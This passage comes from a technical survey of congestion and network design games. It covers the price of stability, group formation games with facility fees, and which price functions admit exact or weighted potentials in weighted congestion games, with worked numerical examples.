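The bound H(n) also holds if players have personal costs that depend only on their own choice, such as the length of their path. These costs enter the potential and the total cost in the same way, so they don't widen the gap between the two. *On Pure and (approximate) Strong Equilibria of Facility Location Games* (Hansen and Telelis, 2008) studies a case in which companies choose where to store copies of digital content, split each location's fixed cost equally, and each pay for their own connection to it. The price of stability can still grow like the logarithm of n if the connection costs are arbitrary. It is at most 2.36 for any number of companies if a direct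 connection never costs more than a detour, and some such cases reach at least 1.45.

What does not carry over is a division in which larger users pay more, because the price then depends on who the users are.

### One-way and two-way links

The three-player example works only if links are one-way. Each player reaches the shared path over a free link. If players could also use the free links backwards, all three could travel to player 3's starting point and split the private path that costs 1/3, which would be both the cheapest outcome and an equilibrium. H(n) is still an upper bound for networks with two-way links, called undirected networks, but the example doesn't show that the price of stability can get that high in them.

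In the journal version of their paper (2008), Anshelevich and colleagues settled the case of two players with a common destination. Each player has a direct link to the destination that costs 2, and a link that costs 1 + ε joins their starting points. The cheapest outcome uses one direct link and the connecting link, for a total of 3 + ε. The player who takes the detour pays 1 + ε for the connecting link and 1 for half of the direct link, so they save ε by switching to their own direct link. The players then pay 4 in total, so the price of stability approaches 4/3 as ε approaches 0.

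The potential alone gives a bound of H(2) = 3/2 here. To prove that 4/3 is the maximum, Anshelevich and colleagues also used the fact that the players stop at an equilibrium. Let x₁ and x₂ be the cost of the links that only player 1 or only player 2 uses in the cheapest outcome, and x₃ the cost of the links they share. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the same amounts at the equilibrium that improving moves reach from there. Since the potential has not risen,

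y₁ + y₂ + 1.5y₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃.

At the equilibrium, player 1 could also follow the links of the cheapest outcome to player 2's starting point and then share player 2's path. Player 1 does not gain from this, so y₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + y₂/2. The same holds with the players exchanged, and adding the two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4(x₁ + x₂). Multiplying the first inequality by 8/3 and this one by 1/3, and then adding them, gives

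3(y₁ + y₂) + 4y₃ ≤ 4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃),

so the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues, in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design*, showed that 4/3 is also the exact value for two players without a common destination.

For more players, the exact value is usually unknown. Kaiser's overview gives the following limits on how high the price of stability can get in undirected networks with fixed building costs.

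| Undirected network | Some games reach about | No game exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, any destinations | 1.571 | 1.634 |
| n players, any destinations | 2.245 | slightly more than H(n/2), for large n |
| n players, common destination | 1.862 | a multiple of log n / log log n |
| Common destination, a player at every other point | 1.818 | 265 |

Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014) proved the general upper bound in *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. They compared the equilibrium with the lowest potential to n other outcomes, one for each player. In a given player's outcome, everyone travels along links of the cheapest outcome to that player's starting point, follows that player's equilibrium path, and then returns along links of the cheapest outcome to their own destination. None of these outcomes can have a lower potential than the equilibrium, and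 combining the resulting inequalities lowers the bound from H(n) by about 0.69. With a thousand players, the bound drops only from 7.49 to about 6.8, still far above the 2.245 that the worst known example reaches.

In undirected networks, the bound grows more slowly if all players share a destination, as Li (2008) showed. If there is also a player at every point except the destination, the price of stability stays below a constant. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved this in *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design* (2020), and Kaiser lowered the constant to 265. Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi extended the constant bound in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (2016) to networks in which some points have no player, as long as no link joins two such points.

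These constant bounds require choosing the order of the moves, because arbitrary improving moves would not guarantee them. The players start at the cheapest outcome, and when one of them adds a new link, players who are nearby in the original network follow and give up their own new links. New links of similar cost therefore stay far apart, which limits their total cost to a constant multiple of the original network's cost.

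Choosing an outcome with the lowest potential would not work either. Kaiser cites Kawase and Makino's result that, even with a player at every point, the outcomes with the lowest potential can cost more than any fixed multiple of the optimum when there are enough players. In such games, the cheapest equilibrium is a local but not a global minimum of the potential.

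## Joining groups that charge fees: when a selfish move raises the potential

Players who split a building cost care only how many others share it, while members of a club usually also care who the others are. *Forming better stable solutions in Group Formation Games* (Anshelevich and Zhu, 2020) studies a game of the second kind. Its motivating example is internet exchange points, sites where internet service providers pass traffic directly to each other. Two providers that do not use the same site must exchange their traffic by a more expensive route.

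In the game, each player joins one facility or stays out, and pays up to three kinds of cost:

- a connection cost for the facility, which can differ from player to player
- a penalty for each friend who is not at the same facility, which the friend pays too
- a fee, meaning the player's share of the facility's fixed cost

All costs are nonnegative, and two friends who both stay out count as separated. A facility is open if it has at least one user, and its users must together cover its full fixed cost, split in any proportions.

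### Free facilities

If facilities cost nothing, the game has an exact potential, Φ₀. It is the sum of all connection costs plus the penalties for separated pairs of friends, with each pair counted once.

When one player moves, nobody else's connection cost changes, and the only penalties that appear or disappear are those between the mover and their friends. Each of these penalties appears once in Φ₀ and once in the mover's cost, with the same value, so both change by the same amount.

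Total cost includes each penalty twice, because both friends pay it, so it can rise when a player gains by leaving a friend. Suppose two friends each pay a penalty of 1 if they are separated, and connecting to the only facility costs 0 for player 1 and 1 + ε for player 2, where ε is small and positive. If both use it, player 2 saves ε by leaving. Φ₀ falls from 1 + ε to 1, but the total cost rises from 1 + ε to 2. The friends are separated in every equilibrium, so even the best equilibrium costs almost twice the optimum.

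Φ₀ is always between half the total cost and the total cost, so the argument for shared building costs shows that some equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum. The worst equilibrium has no such limit. For example, if both friends can connect for free but both stay out, neither gains by joining alone, and they pay 2 in total when they could pay nothing.

Like every finite game with an exact potential, this one is a congestion game. For each pair of friends and each real facility, we can add an imaginary facility that either friend uses whenever they are at the real one. It is free if only one friend uses it, and if both do, each gets a refund equal to their penalty. If every player pays all their penalties in advance, the refunds reproduce the game's costs, and Rosenthal's formula gives Φ₀ up to a constant.

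*On Discrete Preferences and Coordination* (Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren, 2013) used the same once-per-friendship count in an earlier game. Each player has a favourite option, and their cost increases with the distance from their choice to that favourite and to each friend's choice. The price of stability is again at most 2. It is exactly 1 if a player's own preference weighs no more than agreement with a single friend and the options lie along a line or a tree. In the example above, the friends separate because player 2's connection cost is slightly larger than the penalty for losing a friend.

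### Why fees break the potential

Now suppose that two friends with a penalty of 1 share a facility that costs 4, with no connection costs. Each pays a fee of 2. If one leaves, that friend pays the penalty instead of the fee, so their cost falls from 2 to 1. But Φ₀ rises from 0 to 1, because it includes the penalty but not the fees.

The obvious correction is to add the fixed costs of all open facilities:

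Φ(s) = Φ₀(s) + Σ c(f), summed over the open facilities f, where c(f) is the fixed cost of f.

This function also rises, from 4 to 5. The facility is still open, so its cost of 4 remains in Φ, and the penalty of 1 is new. The remaining friend now pays the mover's fee of 2, so the sum of the fees, the only part of them that Φ includes, does not change. If the remaining friend then leaves too, their cost falls from 5 to 1, and so does Φ.

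Φ can rise when a player makes an improving move, so it is not even a generalized ordinal potential. Anshelevich and Zhu still use it to find a stable outcome by restricting the moves.

### Closing a facility that its users won't pay for

Φ still falls when a player's move lowers their cost without fees (connection cost plus penalties) and does not open a closed facility. Φ₀ falls by exactly the reduction in this cost. The fixed costs in Φ fall if the mover was the last user of the old facility and otherwise stay the same. In the example, the departing friend's cost without fees rises from 0 to 1, so this result does not apply.

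Players lose nothing from the restriction on closed facilities. A player who opens a facility alone pays a connection cost and is still separated from every friend, so staying out is at least as good.

To deal with fees, Anshelevich and Zhu ask how much each user would pay to stay. A player's value for their facility is the amount by which their cost without fees would rise if they alone had to leave for their next-best option. In the example, each friend's value is 1, the penalty for separation. The procedure starts at the outcome with the lowest total cost and has three steps:

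1. Players move one at a time, as long as a move lowers the mover's cost without fees.
2. If the users of some facility value it at less than its fixed cost in total, the facility closes. All its users move to their next-best options at once, and the procedure returns to step 1.
3. When no such facility is left, a coordinator sets the fees.

Closing a facility lowers Φ. Its fixed cost disappears, and Φ₀ rises by at most the sum of the users' values, because each value includes the penalties for all the friends the player would leave behind. A friendship between two users of the facility therefore enters both of their values, but Φ₀ includes its penalty only once, and not at all if both go to the same new place. Φ therefore falls by at least the fixed cost minus the sum of the values.

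In the example, the values add up to 2 and the facility costs 4, so the facility closes and both friends leave together. Φ falls from 4 to 1. Leaving together avoids the outcome where one friend stays behind and Φ is 5.

Φ falls at every step and the game has finitely many outcomes, so the procedure reaches step 3. At that point, the users of each open facility together value it at no less than its fixed cost. The coordinator can charge each user up to their value, reducing some fees if the total would exceed the fixed cost. Nobody gains by leaving, because a user who leaves loses at least as much as they save on the fee. If the facility in the example cost 1.5 instead of 4, the coordinator could charge each friend 0.75, or charge one of them 1 and the other 0.5.

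The final outcome costs at most twice the optimum. Total cost differs from Φ only in that it includes each penalty twice, so it lies between Φ and 2Φ, and Φ has not risen since the start. Therefore

cost of the final outcome ≤ 2 · its Φ ≤ 2 · Φ of the optimum ≤ 2 · lowest possible cost.

The example with connection cost 1 + ε shows that the factor 2 can't be improved, even without fees.

### Why players expect no fee elsewhere

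Whether a player wants to leave depends on the fee they expect to pay at the new facility. Anshelevich and Zhu assume that players expect to pay nothing there. Exchange points are private businesses that may not reveal how they set their fees, so a player may be unable to predict the real fee.

The assumption makes the result stronger, because a player who stays even though they expect every other facility to be free would also stay if they expected a positive fee. The final outcome is therefore stable whatever the players believe about fees elsewhere.

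Because of the same optimism, unrestricted moves may never end. Suppose player 1 has a friend at each of two facilities, the penalty for each friendship is 10, and each facility would charge player 1 a fee of 1. At either facility, player 1 pays 11 and expects to pay 10 at the other. As long as the friends stay where they are and the fees do not change, player 1 moves back and forth forever, so no function can fall with every such move. The procedure avoids this because player 1's value for either facility is 0, so the coordinator charges player 1 nothing, and the other users pay the whole cost or the facility closes.

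Expectations also matter if players can join several facilities at once. Two friends then incur the penalty only if they have no facility in common. Anshelevich and Zhu extend the factor of 2 to this case, provided a player leaves at most one facility per move, though the player may join any number.

A small example shows why they need this condition. Player 1 uses facilities A and B, where connecting is free, and could connect to C for 3. One friend uses A and C, the other uses B and C, and each penalty is 5. If player 1 had to leave A, their best option would be to join C for 3, so the value of A is 3. The value of B is likewise 3, and the coordinator may charge both amounts. Player 1 gains nothing by leaving just one facility, but by leaving both and joining C they would save 6 in fees and pay 3.

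### Joint moves that raise the potential

Φ falls when a whole group leaves an underfunded facility, but it need not fall with every joint move. Suppose two friends with a penalty of 1 both stay out, and a free facility has a connection cost of 0.8 for each. If they join together, each pays 0.8 instead of 1. Yet Φ₀ rises from 1 to 1.6, because it includes both connection costs but only one of the two penalties the friends avoid. Because Φ₀ counts each friendship once, it understates both what a group loses by splitting up and what it gains by meeting.

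*Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) studies functions that fall with every joint move that benefits everyone making it. If a finite game has such a function, these moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a strong equilibrium, where no group has such a move.

They prove that bottleneck congestion games have a potential that falls whenever a group moves together and every mover gains. In these games, a player pays the price of the most expensive facility they use, instead of the sum, and prices never fall as users join. After a joint move, every mover pays less than the highest cost any mover paid before it. Another player's cost can rise only if a mover joins the facility that is now their most expensive. That mover pays at least as much as they do, so their new cost is also below the movers' old maximum.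 When all players' costs are listed from highest to lowest, the first entry that changes therefore gets smaller. Adding up a sufficiently high power of every cost gives a number that falls with each such move.

Games about friends often have no such function. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which each player picks a colour from a personal list and wants to match as many friends as possible. There is always an outcome where no two players have a profitable joint move. But in one example, based on the corners and edges of an octahedron, every outcome gives some group of at most three players a profitable joint move, so these moves can go on forever. With only two colours, such moves always end.

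*Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* (2018) considers players who want to differ from their friends instead. In its example, four players gain by moving together, and then four profitable moves by single players lead back to the start, so no function can decrease with every one of the five moves.

### Tolerating small savings

If players move only for large savings, outcomes closer to the optimum become stable. In a ρ-approximate equilibrium, no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of ρ. Anshelevich and Zhu show that for any ρ from 1 to 2 (they write α), some ρ-approximate equilibrium costs at most 2/ρ times the optimum. With ρ = 1.25, the bound is 1.6, compared with 2 for an exact equilibrium (ρ = 1).

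The proof multiplies the penalties in Φ by ρ. Suppose a move changes a player's connection cost from a to a′ and their penalties from b to b′, and cuts their sum by more than a factor ρ, so that ρ(a′ + b′) < a + b. Then

a′ + ρb′ ≤ ρ(a′ + b′) < a + b ≤ a + ρb,

so the new function falls. The procedure works as before, except that the coordinator can charge a user more, up to the point where their whole cost is ρ times that of their next-best option. The new function is at most the total cost and at least ρ/2 times the total cost, which gives the bound 2/ρ. For ρ above 2 the bound would be lower than the optimum, which is impossible.

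At ρ = 2 the new function is the total cost. The procedure starts at the optimum, where this cost is lowest, so it can't make any move, and the optimum is a 2-approximate equilibrium once the coordinator has set the fees. For the same reason, doubling all the penalties in the original game would make the optimum fully stable. This resembles the tolls in ordinary congestion games, since each player would then pay for the harm to their friends as well as to themselves.

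### Paying players to stay

Payments can also keep the players at the optimum. Anshelevich and Zhu prove that if friends at the same facility may pay each other, some set of payments and fees always makes the optimum stable, and nobody has to pay a friend more than the penalty for losing them. In the example with connection cost 1 + ε, player 1 pays player 2 ε to stay, which is much less than the penalty of 1 that player 1 avoids.

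If a coordinator makes the payments instead, the total is at most

(1 − 2/5 · PoS) · lowest possible cost,

where PoS is the price of stability of the game in question. If the best stable outcome costs almost twice the optimum, payments of about a fifth of the optimum's cost are enough. If it costs little more than the optimum, the bound on payments is higher, but players can settle for the stable outcome.

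The proof uses Φ again. For each player, take the cost without fees that they would pay after their best move from the optimum while everyone else stays put, and let B be the sum of these costs. Let C be the fixed costs of the facilities open at the optimum. The coordinator must pay each player what they would save by moving, so the optimum's cost minus all payments equals C + B.

The closing procedure can start from any outcome and ends at a stable one that costs at most twice the starting value of Φ. Anshelevich and Zhu divide the players into two groups and consider three starting points, in which all players, only the first group, or only the second group make their best moves at once. In at least one of these three outcomes, Φ₀ is at most 5/4 · B, because otherwise one of them would cost less than the optimum. None of the three opens a new facility, so Φ in that outcome is at most C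 + 5/4 · B. The procedure therefore leads to a stable outcome that costs at most 5/2 · (C + B), and rearranging this gives the bound on the payments.

### Equal fees that players foresee

A different repair works if the users of a facility always split its cost equally and players know what they would pay after a move. Since each fee then depends only on the number of users, we can replace each facility's cost in Φ by the cost times the harmonic sum H(k) for its k users, as for shared building costs:

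Φ_H(s) = Φ₀(s) + Σ c(f) · H(k_f), summed over the open facilities f.

This is an exact potential because a move changes the harmonic terms by the change in the mover's fee and Φ₀ by the change in the mover's other costs.

The table shows the two friends and the facility that costs 4.

| Friends at the facility | Total cost | Φ (each fixed cost counted once) | Φ_H (with harmonic sums) | Saving of the friend who just left |
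|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Φ_H starts at 4 · 1.5 = 6 and falls with each move by exactly what the mover saves. The friends leave one after the other, so they don't need a joint move.

*Facility Assignment with Fair Cost Sharing* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same function for players and facilities along a line. The players have no friends, and each must choose a facility. Each player's cost is the distance to the facility plus an equal share of the facility's cost. In an equilibrium, each facility serves an unbroken stretch of players, so an algorithm can quickly find the lowest value of the potential.

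In the game with friends, Φ_H is at least half the total cost and at most H(n) times the total cost, where n is the number of players. Some equilibrium therefore costs at most 2H(n) times the optimum. This bound is weaker than the factor of 2 that the closing procedure guarantees, and loose analysis does not explain the whole gap.

Suppose a facility costs 6, with no connection costs, and player 1 is friends with player 2 (penalty 2.9) and player 3 (penalty 1.9). If all three join, each pays 2. Player 3 then leaves and pays the penalty of 1.9. The other two now each pay 3 for the facility, so player 2 leaves and pays 2.9. Player 1 would pay the full 6 plus both penalties by staying, so player 1 also leaves and pays only the penalties. Φ_H falls from 11 to 10.9, then 10.8, then 4.8, but the total cost rises from 6 to 9.6. The only equilibrium is for nobody to join.

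With individual fees, all three players stay. They value the facility at 4.8, 2.9 and 1.9, which together exceed its cost of 6, so the coordinator can charge them 3, 1.8 and 1.2, for example.

The example extends to n players. If the facility costs c and player 1's friends have penalties just below c/2, c/3, …, c/n, everyone leaves under equal fees, and the only equilibrium costs almost 2(H(n) − 1) times the optimum. This ratio is about 2.17 for four players and 3.86 for ten, so the factor of 2 no longer holds with equal fees.

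| | Closing procedure with individual fees | Equal fees |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fees | A coordinator, who needs to know each user's value | A fixed rule |
| Fee that a mover expects at a new facility | None | The equal share after joining |
| Moves that lower the potential | Moves that lower the mover's cost without fees and open no facility; closing an underfunded facility | Every improving move |
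| How players reach a stable outcome | By following the procedure | By any sequence of improving moves |
| Cost of the best stable outcome | At most 2 times the optimum | At most 2H(n) times the optimum |

The game can always have a stable outcome without being a potential game because the coordinator is free to choose the fees. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, study rules that fix in advance how any set of users of a facility would share its cost. They prove that if such a rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game with the given cost functions, all these games are potential games. The individual fees do not follow such a rule, because they depend on the players' friendships and on their options elsewhere. In the example with three players, player 1 pays the most because player 1 would lose two friends by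 leaving.

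## Users of different sizes: which price functions still allow a potential

Rosenthal's potential relies on every user adding the same amount to a facility's load. Many users differ in size, as cars and trucks do on a road. In a weighted congestion game, each player has a fixed size, and a facility's price depends on its load, the sum of its users' sizes. Each player pays size times price, so a truck of size 2 pays twice as much at a facility as a car of size 1. If player i has size dᵢ and chooses the set sᵢ, and ℓ_f(s) is the load of facility f in outcome s, then player i pays

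cᵢ(s) = dᵢ · Σ p_f(ℓ_f(s)), summed over the facilities f in sᵢ.

Some researchers let each player pay the price alone, instead of the price times the player's size dᵢ. Since each player's size is fixed, the improving moves stay the same, but an exact potential for the size-times-price version becomes a weighted potential with weights 1/dᵢ.

### Why the order of arrival matters

Suppose a car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 each choose between facility A and facility B, which is free. The four-cycle test starts with both at B. The car moves to A, the truck moves to A, the car returns to B, and then the truck returns to B. The table shows how each move changes the mover's cost for three prices at A.

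| Price at A | Car joins | Truck joins | Car leaves | Truck leaves | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| load | +1 | +6 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| load squared | +1 | +18 | −9 | −8 | 2 |
| 2 to the power of the load | +2 | +16 | −8 | −8 | 2 |

The game has an exact potential if the price equals the load, but not with either of the other prices. For any price function p, the sum is p(1) + p(3) − 2p(2), which is zero only if the price at load 2 is halfway between the prices at loads 1 and 3.

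Kesselheim's arrival argument shows the cause. Each arriving player now pays their size times the price at the new load. If the price is the load squared and the car arrives first, the car pays 1 and the truck pays 2 · 9 = 18, for a total of 19. If the truck arrives first, it pays 2 · 4 = 8 and the car pays 9, for a total of 17. As in the workshop example, the total depends on the order, here because players pay the prices at loads 1 and 3 in one case and at loads 2 and 3 in the other. If the price equals the load, both orders give 7.

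### The potential for linear prices

Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, credit Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis with an exact potential for prices of the form p(x) = ax + b, where a and b can differ between facilities. It is the total that players pay as they arrive. For a facility with load ℓ, this comes to

a · (ℓ² + Σ dᵢ²)/2 + b · ℓ,

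where the sum runs over the facility's users. The potential Φ adds up these amounts over all facilities.

To check it, take a user of size d and let r be the combined size of the other users, so that ℓ = r + d. The expression then splits into two parts:

[a · (r² + Σ dⱼ²)/2 + b · r] + d · [a(r + d) + b],

where the remaining sum covers only the other users. The first part does not involve the player, and the second is exactly what the player pays at the facility. Φ is therefore the player's cost plus a term that depends only on the others' choices, which makes it an exact potential. If all sizes are 1, it equals Rosenthal's potential.

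The total cost of a facility is aℓ² + bℓ. If a and b are not negative, Φ lies between half the total cost and the total cost, so some equilibrium has total cost at most twice the optimum, as with players of equal size.

The calculation also works if a player has a different size at each facility, or chooses a size along with the facilities, as producers do when they decide how much to sell in each of several markets. Harks and colleagues prove that linear prices are the only continuous ones that guarantee even a weighted potential in all games of either kind.

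### The weighted potential for exponential prices

When every player's size is fixed, exponential prices also work. Suppose each facility's price is p(x) = a · e^(φx) + b, where a and b can differ between facilities but φ is the same for all of them and is not zero. Panagopoulou and Spirakis found a weighted potential for the case where every price is e^x, and Harks and colleagues extended it. For positive φ, the general potential is

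Φ(s) = Σ_f a_f · e^(φℓ_f(s)) + Σᵢ Σ_{f in sᵢ} (1 − e^(−φdᵢ)) · b_f.

When a player of size d joins a facility and raises its load to ℓ, the first sum grows by a · e^(φℓ) − a · e^(φ(ℓ−d)), which equals (1 − e^(−φd)) · a · e^(φℓ). The second sum grows by (1 − e^(−φd)) · b. Together, Φ grows by (1 − e^(−φd)) · p(ℓ), while the player pays d · p(ℓ) at the facility. Leaving reverses both changes. The change in the player's cost is therefore always the change in Φ times

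d / (1 − e^(−φd)),

and this weight depends only on the player's size and on φ. If φ is negative, the same argument works for −Φ.

In the last row of the table, the weights are 2 for the car and 8/3 for the truck. The potential is 2 to the power of the load, so it goes from 1 to 2, 8, 4 and back to 1. Its changes are +1, +6, −4 and −3, and multiplying each by the mover's weight gives the cost changes in the table.

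The exponent must be the same everywhere because each player has only one weight. The car's weight must be 3/4 of the truck's with prices of 2^x, and 2/3 with prices of 3^x. With linear prices that are not constant, the weights must be equal. A game that mixes these prices may therefore have no weighted potential.

### Why no other price functions always work

Harks and colleagues proved that no other price functions offer the same guarantee. The guarantee must hold for every weighted congestion game whose prices all come from a given set of functions, whatever its players, sizes and strategies.

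- Every such game has an exact potential if and only if all the functions are linear, in the sense of ax + b. This assumes that the functions do not shoot up to infinity at any positive load.
- Every such game has a weighted potential if and only if all the functions are linear, or all are exponential with the same φ. This assumes that the functions are continuous.

The proof applies the four-cycle test to two players of sizes x and y while other players put a fixed load z on a facility. Only facilities that both players join or leave during the cycle matter, because the cost changes at all others cancel. At each facility that matters, the sum is zero exactly when

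[p(x+y+z) − p(x+z)] / y = [p(x+y+z) − p(y+z)] / x.

Each side is the average rate at which the price rises from a lower load to x+y+z, so the prices at loads x+z, y+z and x+y+z must lie on a straight line.

As y shrinks towards zero, the left side becomes the slope of the price function at load x+z, and the right side becomes its average slope between loads z and x+z. The slope at every load must therefore equal the average slope from any lower load, which is true only of a straight line. If a price function isn't a straight line, some sizes x, y and z violate the equation, and three players with those sizes give a game without an exact potential. In this game, the player of size z always uses the facility, and each of the other two chooses between it and a facility of their own.

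For weighted potentials, the test divides each player's cost changes by that player's weight. The four changes can then cancel even if the three prices are not on a line, but the ratio of the two weights must be the same for every facility and every load z. Harks and colleagues use players of sizes 1 and 2, measured in some small unit, and take z to be any whole number. The ratio stays fixed only if each increase in price, from one load to the next, is a constant multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 1, the price is linear. Otherwise it grows or decays exponentially.

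A particular game can still have an exact potential with quite different prices. If three players have sizes 1, 2 and 5, the only possible loads are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Harks and colleagues construct a function whose prices at these loads are 0, 5, 10, 8, 10, 10 and 10. It passes every four-cycle test for these players, whatever their strategies, even though the price falls between loads 3 and 5.

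More price functions allow a potential when at most two players can ever use the same facility, as in any two-player game, because there is no third load z to vary. A weighted potential then exists whenever all prices have the form a · m(x) + b for a single strictly rising or strictly falling function m. For the squared price in the table, weights of 4 for the car and 5 for the truck work. The car's two changes add up to −8 and the truck's to +10, and dividing by the weights gives −2 and +2, which cancel.

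### When equilibria disappear

Harks and Klimm (2012) show in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* that a set of continuous prices guarantees an equilibrium in every game with three or more players if and only if the prices are all linear or all exponential with the same φ. This is the same condition as for weighted potentials.

One example uses six facilities whose price is the load cubed. A player of size 1 always uses facilities 3 and 4. A car of size 1 chooses either facilities 1, 2 and 3 or facilities 4, 5 and 6, and a truck of size 2 chooses either facilities 1, 2 and 4 or facilities 3, 5 and 6.

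| | Truck uses 1, 2, 4 | Truck uses 3, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Car uses 1, 2, 3** | 62, 162 | 66, 160 |
| **Car uses 4, 5, 6** | 66, 160 | 62, 162 |

The car's cost is listed first. Sharing two facilities instead of one lowers the car's cost by 4 and raises the truck's by 2. As in matching pennies, one of them can always lower its cost by switching.

The construction uses the function 2p(x) − p(x+1), which is −6, −11 and −10 at loads 1, 2 and 3. The car compares its values at loads 1 and 3, and the truck compares those at loads 2 and 3. Because the function falls and then rises, the car prefers the higher load and the truck the lower one. Harks and Klimm show that any combination of this kind that changes direction leads to a game without an equilibrium, and that only linear and exponential prices rule out such games.

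Prices in common use fall outside these classes. Road planners often use a formula from the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads, in which the price grows with the fourth power of the load. Engineers model delays on communication links as 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity. For either kind of price, there is a three-player game that has the same price function on every facility and no equilibrium.

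The condition is again weaker for two players. All two-player games have an equilibrium if and only if the allowed prices are all monotonic and any two nonconstant prices are linear functions of each other. Two-player games whose prices are all multiples of the squared load therefore always have an equilibrium, but games that mix quadratic and linear prices may not.

### A two-player game with quadratic prices and no equilibrium

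Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, published such a game. A car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 both travel from s to t through a network with two other points, v and w. The one-way links have these prices at load x:

| Link | Price |
|---|---|
| s to t | 47x |
| s to v | 3x² |
| v to t | x² + 44 |
| v to w | 6x² |
| s to w | x + 33 |
| w to t | 13x |

Each player has four routes. The table gives the cost of the car and then that of the truck.

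| | Truck: direct | Truck: via v | Truck: via w | Truck: via v and w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car: direct** | 141, 282 | 47, 120 | 47, 122 | 47, 124 |
| **Car: via v** | 48, 188 | 80, 160 | 48, 122 | 72, 154 |
| **Car: via w** | 47, 188 | 47, 120 | 75, 150 | 73, 150 |
| **Car: via v and w** | 22, 188 | 46, 150 | 48, 148 | 120, 240 |

In an equilibrium, the car's cost would have to be the lowest in its column and the truck's cost the lowest in its row. No cell meets both conditions. If both players always switch to their cheapest route, they end up in this cycle:

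1. The car goes via v and w and the truck via w. They share the link from w to t, so the car switches to the direct link and saves 1.
2. The truck no longer shares a link with the car and switches to the route via v, saving 2.
3. The car returns to the route via v and w, where it now shares only the link from s to v with the truck, and saves 1.
4. The truck avoids the shared link by switching to the route via w, saving 2, and both players are back where they began.

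All four moves are improving, so the game has no potential of any kind. Goemans and colleagues use the term "sink equilibrium" for such a set of outcomes, which players never leave if they always make their best move. With this concept, they bound the average total cost even when play never settles. For polynomial prices, this average is at most a fixed multiple of the optimum, and the multiple depends only on the highest power in the prices.

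Dunkel and Schulz proved that deciding whether a particular game has an equilibrium is NP-complete when prices rise in steps (cited in Giannakopoulos and Poças, 2022, *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games*).

### Strategies that bring equilibria back

The results so far hold when players' strategies can be any sets of facilities. If every player uses exactly one facility and no price falls as load rises, an equilibrium always exists, with no further restriction on the prices.

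The argument for bottleneck congestion games also works here, because each player's only facility is also their most expensive one. If the prices that players pay are listed from highest to lowest, every improving move lowers the first entry that changes, so these lists serve as a generalized ordinal potential. If prices never rise with load, the same argument works with the list ordered from lowest to highest.

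Limiting each player to one facility does not restore an exact or weighted potential, because the theorems of Harks and colleagues still hold. It also does not guarantee an equilibrium if some prices rise with load and others fall. Harks and Klimm give an example without an equilibrium that has three facilities and players of sizes 1, 2 and 4, each of whom can use only two of the facilities. An equilibrium does exist in games with both kinds of prices if there are only two players or if everyone can use every facility.

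The guarantee for rising prices also extends to some games in which players use several facilities. Harks and Klimm report a theorem of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking that equilibria exist for all positive prices that never fall with load if players' strategies are the bases of a matroid, a family of equally large sets with an exchange property. For example, a player might choose any three facilities from a list. If a player's set is not the cheapest one available, the player can lower the cost by replacing a single facility, much as if the player used only one. For any other strategy structure, some game with such prices has no equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) proves that equilibria also exist with matroid strategies in a broader model, where the price can depend on which players use a facility and players need not add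 up prices.

Restricting the network can also guarantee an equilibrium. In 2001, Libman and Orda gave the first example of a two-player network game without an equilibrium and asked which networks with one origin and one destination always have an equilibrium. Milchtaich later identified all such networks when players can use links in both directions.

If players can split their size among facilities, the potential for linear prices still works, with the amount a player places on each facility replacing the player's size. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium when prices, which need not be linear, are smooth, strictly increasing and convex, and the players' options have a structure that generalises matroids. A simple example of this structure is a player who can spread a fixed amount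 freely over a set of facilities.

### A continuum of tiny players

Price functions matter so much in these games because each player's size changes the price they pay. In a continuum of players, each is too small to affect any load alone, so this effect disappears. Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) study such games in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*. Each player chooses one facility and pays its price, not multiplied by the player's size, plus a personal cost that depends on the player and the facility.

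If the price depends only on the number of users, the game has a potential for any continuous price function. The potential is the sum of the personal costs and, for each facility, the area under the price curve from zero to the current number of users.

There is no exact potential when prices rise with load and some players add more to the load than others. Suppose electric cars choose between charging stations whose prices depend on the total energy demanded. A car that needs a lot of energy raises the price for a car that needs little by more than the second car raises it for the first. An exact potential requires these two effects on cost to be equal.

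Multiplying each player's costs by their energy demand makes any two players' effects on each other equal, so the game has a weighted potential however the price varies with total demand. This generally fails if the price depends on two different measures of load, such as the energy that cars demand and the time they occupy a charger, because the weights would have to reflect how much each measure affects the price, which can change from one outcome to another.

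A pure equilibrium exists even without a potential if prices vary continuously with the players' choices and hardly any players are exactly indifferent between two facilities. To prove this, Dupont and colleagues add random noise to each player's costs, so that the share of players who choose each facility changes smoothly with prices. A fixed-point theorem then gives shares that are consistent with the prices they cause, and letting the noise shrink to zero yields a pure equilibrium. If prices depend on finitely many load measures and never fall when one of them rises, the equilibrium is unique.

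## Approximate potentials for users of different sizes

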